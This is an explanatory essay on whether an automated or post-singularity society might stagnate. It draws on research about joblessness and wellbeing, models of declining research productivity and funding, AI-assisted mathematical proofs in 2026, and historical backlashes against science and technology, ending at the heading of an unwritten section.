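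OpenResearch, an American non-profit, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Those who received the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and only the younger ones showed some sign of studying more. Their stress fell at first, but the improvement soon faded. The trial is good evidence about the effects of a modest supplement but much weaker evidence about life without work, because few people can live on $12,000 a year and everyone knew when the payments would end.

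Together, these results make it unlikely that people would quit work en masse while jobs exist, but they do not show that people need jobs. A winner who keeps working may like the work, or may just have nobody to spend a free weekday with.

### Losing a job and leaving one

Unemployed people and pensioners both live without work, but their lives go very differently. Chan and colleagues report that losing a job lowers life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income can explain. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed were 79% more likely to die in that year than they would otherwise have been, and still 11% more likely 20 years later. Day-to-day mood suffers less, because unemployed people spend more of the day on leisure, which is often more pleasant than work. Their average mood can therefore match that of people with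 jobs, even while they judge their lives to be going badly.

Retirees seem to fare much better. In several large surveys, more than 90% of American pensioners said they were satisfied. One study that followed people through retirement found little change in wellbeing for about 70% of them, a dip followed by recovery for 25%, and steady improvement for 5%. No group's wellbeing fell permanently, although the study included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

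Much of the difference seems to come from choice. Between 20% and 30% of retired people say they had to stop working, for example because of bad health or a layoff. They fare worse than those who wanted to stop, even when researchers allow for health and income. Similarly, studies of mothers found that those who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than those who had a job but would rather have been at home. Lack of choice may also have harmed Keynes's bored wives more than leisure did.

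Other people's expectations also affect how people feel about being out of work. German researchers followed unemployed people who reached pension age and officially became retired. Their income and daily routine hardly changed, but their satisfaction with life rose significantly, presumably because they no longer felt that they ought to have a job. Unemployment also harms people's wellbeing less when their partners or neighbours are out of work, even though jobs are harder to find where unemployment is high.

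Most people who stopped working because of automation would not have chosen to, which is the worst feature of unemployment, but nobody could blame them, which is the best feature of retirement. If machines took every job within a few years, the German result suggests that much of the shame would disappear. A slow or patchy change would be harder, since those who lost their jobs early would still live among neighbours who had theirs. In one American poll that Chan and colleagues cite, 67% of respondents said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

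### What a job provides besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that work also gives people a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Her critic David Fryer replied that unemployed people suffer mainly because they are short of money and cannot plan ahead. An Australian study that tested both ideas found that money worries predicted distress best, but that status, structure and shared purpose also mattered.

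The table sets what a job provides against the other sources that Chan and colleagues found.

| What a job provides | Does its loss do harm? | Where else people find it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes, and money worries are the best predictor of distress | Savings, benefits, a share in the machines |
| Structure for the day | Yes | Volunteering |
| Status | Yes, especially where people think everyone ought to work | Retirement, which many people see as earned |
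| Shared purpose | Yes | Volunteering |
| Social contact | Little, apart from the effects of poverty and stigma | Friends and family |
| Mental exercise | Yes, since early retirement lowers scores on cognitive tests | Volunteering, hobbies and the arts |

Activities that replace work need not take much time. Some studies of older people found benefits from one hour of volunteering a week, and little further gain beyond two hours. Healthy and cheerful people are more likely to volunteer, which may explain some of the apparent benefit. The evidence that retirement impairs cognition is stronger, because it uses differences between countries' pension rules, which individuals do not choose.

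Governments could also provide jobs that the economy doesn't need. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens, often with good pay and light duties, and public employees in Arab countries report being happier than private-sector workers. This resembles Keynes's plan to spread the remaining work thinly. The arrangement was vulnerable because it depended on oil. After the oil price fell in 2014, governments cut subsidies and often repressed protests. Payments from an automated economy could be as insecure.

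### A whole society without work

Every person in these studies lived in a society where others still worked. Even the Gulf's public employees relied on millions of foreign workers. A bored lottery winner can go back to work, and a pensioner can be proud of having worked. Nobody has observed people who grew up expecting never to work, among others who expected the same. Such people might feel no loss, or they might never acquire the habits and friendships that help today's pensioners enjoy their freedom.

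The studies are even less informative about Bostrom's deep redundancy. A pensioner who drives a sick neighbour to hospital is doing something useful, and Chan and colleagues report that volunteering helps volunteers more when they feel appreciated. If the car could drive itself and a machine were better company on the way, offering a lift might do the pensioner much less good. The benefits of volunteering could therefore shrink when people most needed them.

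One famous animal experiment seems to fill this gap, because every member of the group lived in plenty. In 1968 the American researcher John B. Calhoun put four pairs of mice into a pen about 2.6 metres square. He supplied all the food, water and nesting material they could use and kept out predators. The population doubled roughly every 55 days until it reached about 600, then grew more slowly and peaked at 2,200. By then many males fought constantly, and mothers were neglecting or attacking their young. Other males, which Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", neither fought nor mated, and did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. Breeding stopped, and the colony eventually died out.

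The mice in Calhoun's colony had two problems besides comfort, although people often cite the colony as proof that comfort destroys a society. At the peak there were more than 300 mice for every square metre of floor, and none could leave. In the wild, young mice that fail to win a place in a group usually go elsewhere, but in the pen they had to stay. Calhoun himself blamed the breakdown on too many adults competing for too few social roles. Crowding alone doesn't have this effect on people. Hong Kong is one of the most crowded places in the world, and its residents are among the longest-lived.

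Calhoun's explanation suggests one way a society without jobs could go wrong, since jobs now supply many of the roles through which adults earn respect. But unlike mice, people can invent new roles, as they do when they start a choir or a football league. An experimenter who wanted to isolate the effect of plenty, even on mice, would have to compare Calhoun's pen with one that had the same food but let the mice leave.

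## Science running out of results or support

Research is one role that a society without jobs could still offer, as long as there is something left to discover and someone to fund the work. If results or funding run out, progress can stop even in a society that badly wants more discoveries.

### Lem's crisis and Horgan's limit

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem was one of the first to treat this as a danger to civilisation. In *Summa Technologiae*, written in 1963, he predicted an "information crisis", in which there would be too few scientists to handle the information civilisation needed. According to Panov, the number of scientists, publications and discoveries was then doubling every 10 to 15 years. Lem expected this growth to end between 1990 and 2030, because he calculated that if it continued, everyone on Earth would be a scientist within about 50 years.

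That date was much too early. If one person in 1,000 was a scientist at the start, it would take ten doublings to reach everyone, or 100 to 150 years at that pace. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the date, because no society can employ more people in laboratories than it has. Growth has already slowed. By UNESCO's count, the number of researchers rose by about 14% between 2014 and 2018, a rate that would double it in a little over 20 years. The slowdown is not yet a crisis, and the limit applies only to human scientists. Lem hoped to escape it through "information farming", in which theories would grow like crops, without anybody having to think of them.

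The science writer John Horgan argues in *The End of Science* (1996) that nature itself limits science, because the greatest discoveries can be made only once, just as explorers could map the Earth only once. Physicists already have relativity and quantum mechanics, and biologists have natural selection and the structure of DNA. In his view, their successors can fill in details, apply what is known, or speculate about things no experiment can test.

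Physics since 1996 gives Horgan some support. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 and the detection of gravitational waves in 2015 both confirmed decades-old predictions. But in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which surprised nearly everyone and still has no agreed explanation. A gap that large makes it hard to argue that physics is nearly complete.

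*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Ray Kurzweil's general answer to predictions of a plateau. He accepts that each technology grows fast and then levels off, but says that a new one takes over each time, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. This describes the history of computing well, but it doesn't guarantee that there will always be a successor. Fisher and Severini also recount how the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal mining into a law of acceleration and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

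### Panov's loop

Panov thinks science could decline long before it ran out of things to discover. He defines science narrowly, as knowledge that others can reproduce by experiment or deduction, and describes a loop with five steps:

1. Each new problem is more complex than the last, so the cost of a discovery rises.
2. Budgets don't keep up, so discoveries slow down.
3. The public hears of fewer discoveries and loses interest in science.
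4. Governments cut funding.
5. Discoveries slow down further, and the loop starts again.

Panov points out that lone scientists now rarely do the kind of work they did a century ago, and that many problems need huge machines and money from several countries. His main example of a funding cut is the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that the US Congress cancelled in 1993. He warns that science could decline so fast that many of those involved would not understand what was happening until it was too late.

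The collider is also an example of how the loop can fail when one country loses interest in a science but another is willing to pay for it. European governments went on to build a smaller accelerator near Geneva, where physicists found the Higgs boson.

Panov also expects ethical limits on science, because the restraint a civilisation needs to survive its worst crises will extend to research. He cites opposition to human cloning and a Moscow lawsuit over Deep Impact, a NASA mission that struck a comet with a projectile to study its composition. The plaintiff, Marina Bai, sought compensation for moral damage and lost, but Panov says many astronomers also thought the method barbaric. In 2003 NASA steered its Galileo probe into Jupiter so that microbes from Earth could not reach Europa, a moon that might have life.

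Neither space example shows that ethics has held science back much. Deep Impact went ahead, and Galileo had already spent eight years at Jupiter and was almost out of fuel. Rules against contamination do restrict research on Mars by keeping most rovers away from the places where life is most likely. Panov treats such limits as a sign of moral progress, separate from the general distrust of science that he also mentions.

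He sees no serious grounds for thinking that science is exhausted, but he argues that the belief could harm science even if it were false. If voters expect no more great discoveries in physics, they may refuse to pay for the next accelerator. Physicists would then discover less, and the voters would seem to have been right. The pessimism could spread to the rest of science.

A single expensive field could plausibly lose support, but there is little sign of this in science as a whole. John Horgan's *The End of Science* attracted a great deal of attention in 1996, but between 1998 and 2003 Congress still doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of America's medical research.

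### What a fall in funding does

A made-up example, far simpler than Panov's 2009 mathematical model of the decline, shows how much the loop could matter. Suppose the cost of a discovery rises by 5% a year. If funding stays constant, the number of discoveries made each year falls to 61% of its starting level after ten years (1/1.05¹⁰).

Suppose that each year governments cut funding by the same percentage as discoveries fell the year before. Rising costs had already reduced discoveries by about 5% the year before the cuts began, so the first cut is about 5%. With less money and higher costs, discoveries then fall by about 9%, so the next cut is about 9%. The cuts keep growing, and after *n* years funding is 1.05^(−*n*(*n*+1)/2) of its original level.

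| Year | Discoveries if funding is constant | Funding in the loop | Discoveries in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| 5 | 78% | 48% | 38% |
| 10 | 61% | 7% | 4% |

The collapse depends on how strongly governments react to falling discoveries. If they cut funding by only half the percentage drop in discoveries, the cuts level off at about 5% a year. After ten years, funding is still about two-thirds of its original level and discoveries are about 40% of theirs. This decline is serious, but slow enough for people to notice it and change course.

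If AI lowers the cost of a discovery, discoveries and funding drive each other up instead of down. Suppose the cost falls each year by the same proportion as it rose in the first example. With constant funding, scientists make 63% more discoveries after ten years. If funding rises with discoveries, it grows about 15-fold and discoveries about 24-fold. Funding could not keep growing that fast for long, because rich countries spend nearly 3% of their income on research and development, and 15 times as much would take about 40% of it unless the economy also grew.

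Panov expects science budgets after the singularity to be constant at best, because the same restraint would limit the use of resources. In a later version of the argument, he adds that this would not apply to a civilisation expanding into space. It also would not apply to an economy in which robots build more robots. If output grew by 30% a year, a science budget that remained a constant share of it would double in under three years.

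### Rising costs so far

Economists have measured the first step of the loop, and it is real. In many models of growth,

growth rate of the economy = number of researchers × research productivity,

where research productivity is the growth that each researcher produces. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured both terms for individual products, firms and industries. They found research productivity falling sharply almost everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

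For the United States as a whole, they found that research productivity falls by about 5% a year, halving about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep incomes growing at the same rate. Graphs described in Conversable Economist's *Is It Getting Harder for Research to Boost Productivity?* (2020) show that the number of American researchers has multiplied, while productivity growth has only moved up and down a little.

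Falling research productivity is bad for growth, but the response to it is evidence against Panov. By his reasoning, it should have led to cuts. Instead, Bloom and colleagues report that large increases in research effort made up for it. Chip companies hired more engineers because customers would pay for faster chips, regardless of public interest in semiconductor physics. The loop is more likely in subjects such as astronomy and particle physics, where taxpayers get little from a discovery except the pleasure of knowing it.

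The meaning of "harder" is also disputed. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a constant percentage of growth should be the benchmark. Doubling the number of components on a chip from 2,000 to 4,000 adds 2,000, while doubling it from two billion adds a million times as many. If that takes 18 times the researchers, each has added about 56,000 times as many components as a researcher in the early 1970s. By that measure, ideas have become much easier to find. Percentages are the right measure for working out how much research it takes to keep incomes growing at 2% a year, but not for judging whether there is less left to discover.

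### Fewer people to do research

More researchers can make up for falling productivity only as long as a society can find them. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones asks what happens if the population shrinks, as it will if birth rates stay below about two children per woman. In this model, people produce ideas, and a constant share of them do research. If the population falls by a proportion *η* each year, income per person doesn't just grow more slowly. It approaches a ceiling, which as a multiple of today's income is

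(1 + *βg*/*η*)^(1/*β*),

where *g* is the growth rate at the start and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table gives the ceiling for growth that starts at 2% a year.

| *β* | Population falls 0.5% a year | Population falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideas never get harder to find) | 55 times | 7.4 times |
| 1 | 5 times | 3 times |
| 3.1 (the estimate for the US economy) | 2.3 times | 1.9 times |

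With the American estimate and a population that falls by 1% a year, people would never become even twice as rich as they are now. Incomes would have a ceiling even if ideas never got harder to find, because a shrinking population produces fewer of them each year. Growth could continue if birth rates rose enough to stop the population from falling.

Society could delay reaching the ceiling by moving more people into research. If the share of researchers rose from one person in 1,000 to one in 100, the number of researchers could stay constant for about 230 years while the population fell by 1% a year. But the share can't rise beyond the whole population, which is the same limit that had to stop the growth Lem described.

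Jones's argument, like Lem's, assumes that researchers are human. If machines can do research, the number of researchers depends on computing power, and a country with half its current population could have a thousand times as many researchers as it has now. Population decline is therefore a strong reason to expect stagnation only if there is no singularity.

### The proofs of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. It was one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Some of the credit is in dispute. In November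 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with extensive help from AI, proved that this can happen without any outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. That month AI also helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859.

Computer scientists were similarly surprised. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, November 2026) announced that OpenAI's systems had solved what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation, the study of finding the best of many options.

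These results are strong evidence against one way science could run out of results. The lack of progress on Navier–Stokes before September, which someone could have taken as a sign that mathematics was reaching its limits, turned out to reflect the limits of human mathematicians. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did about 100 years of nonstop work, which is more than any person can do but not much for a data centre.

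Callaghan (2025), in *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery*, expects something like this in every field. He argues that AI is making ideas so easy to produce that the hard part will be choosing the ones that meet human needs. In his model, the chance that a line of research succeeds is 1/(1 + *θ*), where *θ* is the uncertainty in the field, so the chance is 50% at *θ* = 1 and 91% at *θ* = 0.1. Uncertainty falls as knowledge builds up, and past a threshold it almost disappears.

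Callaghan assumes that each discovery makes the next one easier, which is the part of the model that most needs proof. Bloom and colleagues found that research has been getting harder. AI may have reversed this in mathematics, but the threshold is also an assumption, and Callaghan offers the models as tools for discussion.

Mathematics is also an unusually easy case, because it needs no equipment beyond a computer and a machine can check the answer. A biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. Physicists who want to test theories of quantum gravity directly would need collisions at about 10¹⁶ teraelectronvolts (TeV). The Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres in circumference, reaches about 14 TeV. With the same magnets, a ring that reached the higher energy would be more than 2,000 light years in circumference, and cheap robots wouldn't help much with building it. A superintelligence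 might find an indirect test, but if there isn't one, this part of physics would be exhausted in Horgan's sense, however clever the physicists were.

### Whether people stay interested

Panov's loop depends on more discoveries bringing more public interest, which might not happen when machines make the discoveries. Young mathematicians are the first people to face this question. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so they had not yet seen most of the autumn's proofs.

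A drop that large in a couple of months is striking, but it doesn't necessarily mean that students lost interest. A student might expect to leave because universities will hire fewer mathematicians, or because there seems little point in spending four years on a problem that a machine could solve in an afternoon. The first student still loves mathematics but needs a salary, and might well carry on with a secure income from an automated economy. The second would stop even with that income. The 70% figure doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and it records what people expected to do, not what they did.

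Mathematicians still have work that machines have not taken over. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster method, which many computer scientists had thought impossible, for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and they simplified and strengthened it. Explaining a proof may satisfy some people as much as finding one, at least until machines can explain proofs better than people do.

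The public might hear less about science even as research sped up. *Postsingular Science* (2025) predicts that research will no longer depend on how much people can read or how many experiments they can run. Results would go straight to whoever could use them, rather than to journals, as "epistemic tokens" that contain only the finding. For example, a hospital's computers might receive details of a new treatment that no doctor had read about.

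Medicine could probably survive a loss of support for science, since patients will pay for a treatment whether or not they know where it came from. Pure mathematics and astronomy have no such customers. Research in these subjects might become cheap enough to need hardly any support, but a large telescope would still use land and materials that other people wanted.

The number of people who understand the results could also fall quickly. If nobody joined a profession in which careers last 40 years, half of its members would retire within 20. Long lives would slow the decline, as would amateurs who studied mathematics for pleasure. Without either, computers could still check every new theorem, but few people could advise the public on whether the next one was worth paying for.

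## Backlash against science and technology

A backlash against science and technology is organised hostility, which may involve banning science or destroying equipment. Private complaints about computers don't count, and neither does a loss of interest that only leads people to stop funding science.

Backlash against science and technology has four main causes: machines take away livelihoods, people fear a disaster, discoveries threaten someone's authority, or the public resents experts. A singularity would affect each cause differently. For example, shared abundance could remove most of the reason to fight over jobs, but it would do little to reduce resentment of experts.

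### Lost livelihoods

Many of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had no objection to machines as such, although their name now stands for hatred of technology. Knitters in Nottinghamshire had worked on stocking frames for about two centuries. They mostly attacked the frames of employers who cut their pay or used untrained workers to make shoddy stockings, a tactic the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot". In Yorkshire, however, the machines themselves threatened the men who finished woollen cloth, because new shearing frames did their work. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled counties.

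Statistical evidence is better for the farm workers who rioted in 1830 and signed threatening letters "Captain Swing". Threshing, which loosens grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer workers. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

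Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with one. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which could distort this comparison, so the paper also compares parishes by soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers preferred to sow on light soils. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots in 1830, although they had not had more unrest before.

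By this method, each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is inflated because the records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertised one. If the records include one machine in nine, each actual machine led to about 0.7 more riots, which is still a large effect.

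In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, presumably because workers there could leave for other jobs. Full automation would remove that option, since no town would be hiring. A secure income might make up for the loss, but a meagre one probably wouldn't, since English labourers rioted in 1830 despite having poor relief.

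Soldiers put down the Swing riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, few of which were carried out. Yet the labourers did delay the technology. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years.

### Fear of disaster

Nuclear power is the clearest case of rich countries giving up a working technology out of fear. In 1978 Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station. Italy closed its reactors after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Germany shut eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident in 2011 and its last three in 2023.

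These decisions had little to do with the average harm. Coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022) that the closures after Fukushima cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution from the fossil-fuel plants that replaced some of the lost power.

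Both fear and economics contributed to nuclear power's decline. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because building costs had soared and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The effects of fear and economics are hard to separate, since public worry led to stricter safety rules, which raised costs. France, a rich democracy whose public had the same reasons for fear, still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors.

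Germans who marched against nuclear reactors were not rejecting science. Their country heavily subsidised solar panels and wind turbines and kept spending about 3% of national income on research and development. Fear of a technology can also fade. Japan shut all its reactors after Fukushima but has since restarted more than a dozen, and Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

A superintelligence that saved millions of lives a year could still face a backlash after one spectacular accident, especially from people who expected to live for centuries.

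### Threatened authority

Rulers and clergy may oppose a discovery because it is true and people might believe it. *Forbidden Fruits* (Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2021) presents an economic model of this motive, in which some discoveries raise output but contradict religious doctrine. A government can let these discoveries spread or spend resources to censor them, and religious leaders can spend resources to reinterpret the doctrine to fit the new knowledge.

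In simplified form, a government blocks a discovery when

*b* > *g* + *c*,

where *b* is what it and its supporters lose if belief weakens, *g* is the gain in output, and *c* is the cost of censorship. If *b* is 8, *g* is 5 and *c* is 1, the government blocks the discovery. If reinterpretation cuts *b* to 3, it lets the discovery through. The medieval Church first banned Aristotle's works on nature and later, after Thomas Aquinas had reconciled them with Christianity, taught them as doctrine.

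Countries in the model tend towards one of three conditions. In one, science advances and religion declines. In another, the state protects religion from science, so knowledge stagnates and religious leaders have no reason to adapt. In the third, which the economists call "American", science advances while religion adapts and survives. In a numerical version of the model, a country in the American condition has a 5% chance per 25-year generation of moving to the most strongly theocratic one. Once there, it has an 80% chance of staying each generation, so the condition lasts about 125 years on average. Rising inequality makes the move more likely because it gives rich and poor believers more reason to ally.

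Bénabou and colleagues also find fewer patents per person in more religious countries and American states, after controlling for other influences on innovation. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that religious governments caused the difference by blocking inventions.

A singularity would make *g* enormous, so blocking discoveries would sacrifice far more output. But rulers might no longer have to choose between raising output and protecting religious belief. For example, a machine-run hospital could cure patients with methods based on evolution without anyone teaching evolution.

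The best-known historical test case is the medieval Islamic world, which led in science for centuries. *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science* (Chaney, 2023) draws on records of 31,888 authors who died between 800 and 1500. The table gives the number and share who worked on science, and the shares with known posts in madrasas (colleges of religious law) or in secular administration.

| Century of death | Scientists | Number of scientists | Madrasa posts | Secular officials |
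|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800s | 3.5% | 100 | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| 900s | 4.0% | 211 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 1000s | 3.0% | 194 | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| 1100s | 2.7% | 142 | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| 1200s | 3.0% | 161 | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 1300s | 2.0% | 75 | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| 1400s | 1.4% | 40 | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Chaney argues that conservative religious leaders gained power from the eleventh century and made it less rewarding to study subjects that undermined them. Commentaries on earlier books rose from under 10% of all works to over 30%. In the eastern regions, the share of scientists fell from 5.0% before 1000 to about 3.5% in the eleventh century, two centuries before the Mongols came, so invasion probably doesn't explain the whole decline. But the share fell again, from 3.7% to 2.5%, in the century after the Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, so invasion may have made matters worse.

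The historian Sonja Brentjes, replying to another author, says it is "simply not true" that madrasas stopped science. She names madrasa teachers who were also noted astronomers and mathematicians, such as Nasir al-Din al-Tusi in the thirteenth century and Taqi al-Din in the sixteenth. Traversing Tradition's *Sonja Brentjes on the Post-Classical Sciences* (2026) adds that rulers known for persecuting some philosophers paid others, and that physicians received the most generous patronage.

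Individual great scientists can't disprove a fall in the average, but they show that religious colleges could house good science. They also give reason to doubt the counts, because a man who taught both law and astronomy may appear in the records only as a jurist. Taqi al-Din's career supports both sides. He did advanced astronomy at an observatory in Istanbul, but the sultan had it demolished in 1580, soon after it was finished.

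The table could also reflect a loss of patronage. Administrators had been among the main patrons of science, partly because they needed mathematics for their work. As they disappeared, scientists would have lost support even if no cleric had objected to them. Chaney treats the decline of the administrators and the rise of the clerics as one process and accepts that the data cannot cleanly isolate the cause.

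### Resentment of experts

After Germany lost the First World War, many educated Germans turned against reason, progress and the exact sciences. They admired Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* and disliked the idea that nature runs like a machine. In 1971 the historian Paul Forman argued that German physicists responded by giving up causality, the principle that causes fully determine events. Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler (2011) explain in *The Forman Thesis* that several did so before 1925, when quantum mechanics seemed to require it.

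Critics doubt that the public mood shaped the physics. *Forman Thesis and the Reception of Quantum Mechanics* reviews their replies. John Hendry pointed out that only a handful of physicists rejected causality, mainly for reasons internal to physics. He argued that historians should look for their motives in technical work and private letters instead of public speeches. P. Kraft and P. Kroes objected that physicists did not routinely connect quantum theory with a lack of causality until after 1927. A rival account traces indeterminism to physicists in Vienna before the war. Forman disputes that account in a research project he describes in CHSTM's *An Empirico-Critical Examination of "Vienna Indeterminism"*.

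Later work by David Bohm and John Bell supports Forman on one point, because it showed that causal readings of quantum mechanics are possible and so the equations alone did not force physicists to abandon causality. But even if Forman is completely right, the public's hostility changed how physicists interpreted their theory and did not slow their research. The 1920s were among the most productive years in the history of physics.

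Germany's lead in physics ended after 1933, when a Nazi law drove Jewish scientists out of the universities. Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, was among those who left. The law did far more damage to German physics than public hostility to science did.

### O'Reilly's new dark age

Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer books who once studied classics, fears that all this could happen on a much larger scale. Writing for Edge, he imagines a world that fails to solve problems such as climate change and ageing populations, loses faith in science and sinks into "a new dark age". He thinks the first dark age was partly a choice to turn away from knowledge. He points to Saint Jerome, who gave up the classics in 375 after dreaming that he was whipped for loving Cicero more than Christ, and to the Christians in Alexandria who murdered the mathematician and philosopher Hypatia in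 415.

Jerome did not keep his promise very well. His opponent Rufinus complained, in a text included in *Nicene and Post-Nicene Fathers, Ser. II, Vol. III*, that Jerome's later writing was still full of pagan authors. Jerome replied, in a text available from Bible Hub, that Rufinus was holding him to a promise he had made in a dream.

*The Life, Work and Death of Hypatia* reports that most scholars now link Hypatia's murder to a power struggle between the city's governor and its bishop. Her surviving work seems to consist of clear editions of older mathematics for students, not discoveries that frightened the Church. Such work continued after Christians killed her. In the sixth century, Isidore of Miletus, an architect of the church of Hagia Sophia, was editing Archimedes.

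Historians have also challenged the claim that Christianity caused the demise of ancient science, which *Galileo Goes to Jail and Other Myths about Science and Religion* lists as a myth. There was some suppression, as when the emperor Justinian stopped pagans from teaching philosophy in Athens in 529. But western Europe had also lost the cities, taxes and trade that paid for scholars, so its decline is poor evidence that a society can simply choose ignorance.

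O'Reilly's better argument is that the world now has a single civilisation. In the past, when learning declined in one region, another carried it on, but a worldwide revolt against science would leave nobody to carry it on. The dark age he describes would follow a failure to solve the world's problems, though, so it is more likely to happen instead of a singularity than after one.

### Hostility today

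Surveys show little sign of a general revolt against science. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 72,000 people. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average fell below the midpoint. Most people thought scientists were competent, but only 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views, a complaint that could grow into resentment.

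People are much less comfortable with AI. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Across 25 countries, typically 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited. Yet about two-thirds of Americans wanted AI to help develop new medicines, so their concern may depend on how it is used.

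American politicians and schools have begun to act on such worries. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, November 2026). New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, September 2026).

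None of this amounts to hostility to science. A school may ban chatbots so that children learn more mathematics. Some of the pressure for restraint comes from the industry itself. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their request is closer to Charles Jones's case for giving up some growth for safety than to machine-breaking.

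Scientists may also come to resent machines that do science. The mathematician Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, borrows the phrase "Middle Ages in reverse" for a future in which computers certify theorems that no human can follow. Knowledge keeps growing in this future, but people have to accept it on authority. Mathematicians hid their work before journals existed, and Gamburd expects that they may do so again to stop AI companies from taking it.

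### Whether bans can hold

Vernor Vinge expects competition to defeat any ban on superintelligence, even if every government were terrified of the result. He thinks competition would also defeat strict safety rules, because machines without them would be more capable.

A country has reason to keep to a ban if

*G* < *pL*,

where *G* is its gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of being caught, and *L* is what it would then lose. Past bans have varied a great deal in *G* and *p*.

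| What countries agreed or chose to forbid | Gain from cheating | Chance of being caught | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Possibly large in a war | Low | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme |
| Nuclear test explosions | Moderate | High, because instruments detect the tremors | Only North Korea tested between 1999 and 2025 |
| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Small, once substitutes existed | High, because scientists monitor the air | Some Chinese factories cheated, and emissions fell after scientists noticed |
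| Cloning babies | Small | Moderate | No confirmed birth |

So restraint can last for decades, which Vinge's argument doesn't allow for, but mostly where cheating brings little gain or is easy to detect. The gain from superintelligence could be larger than any in the table. It might also make *L* close to zero, since a country that built it first could be too strong to punish. A ban would then have to catch cheats before they finished building it. The huge data centres that train today's best models are hard to hide, but a ban would become harder to enforce as better methods reduced the computing power needed.

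Rivals may take a long time to punish a country that rejects a technology. Bénabou and colleagues date an Ottoman ban on printing to 1515 and report that printing became significant in the Muslim world only in the early nineteenth century, when governments were modernising to defend themselves. Some historians doubt that there was ever a formal ban, but the delay lasted about three centuries either way. A country that gave up superintelligence while its neighbours kept it would probably have far less time.

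### A revolt after superintelligence

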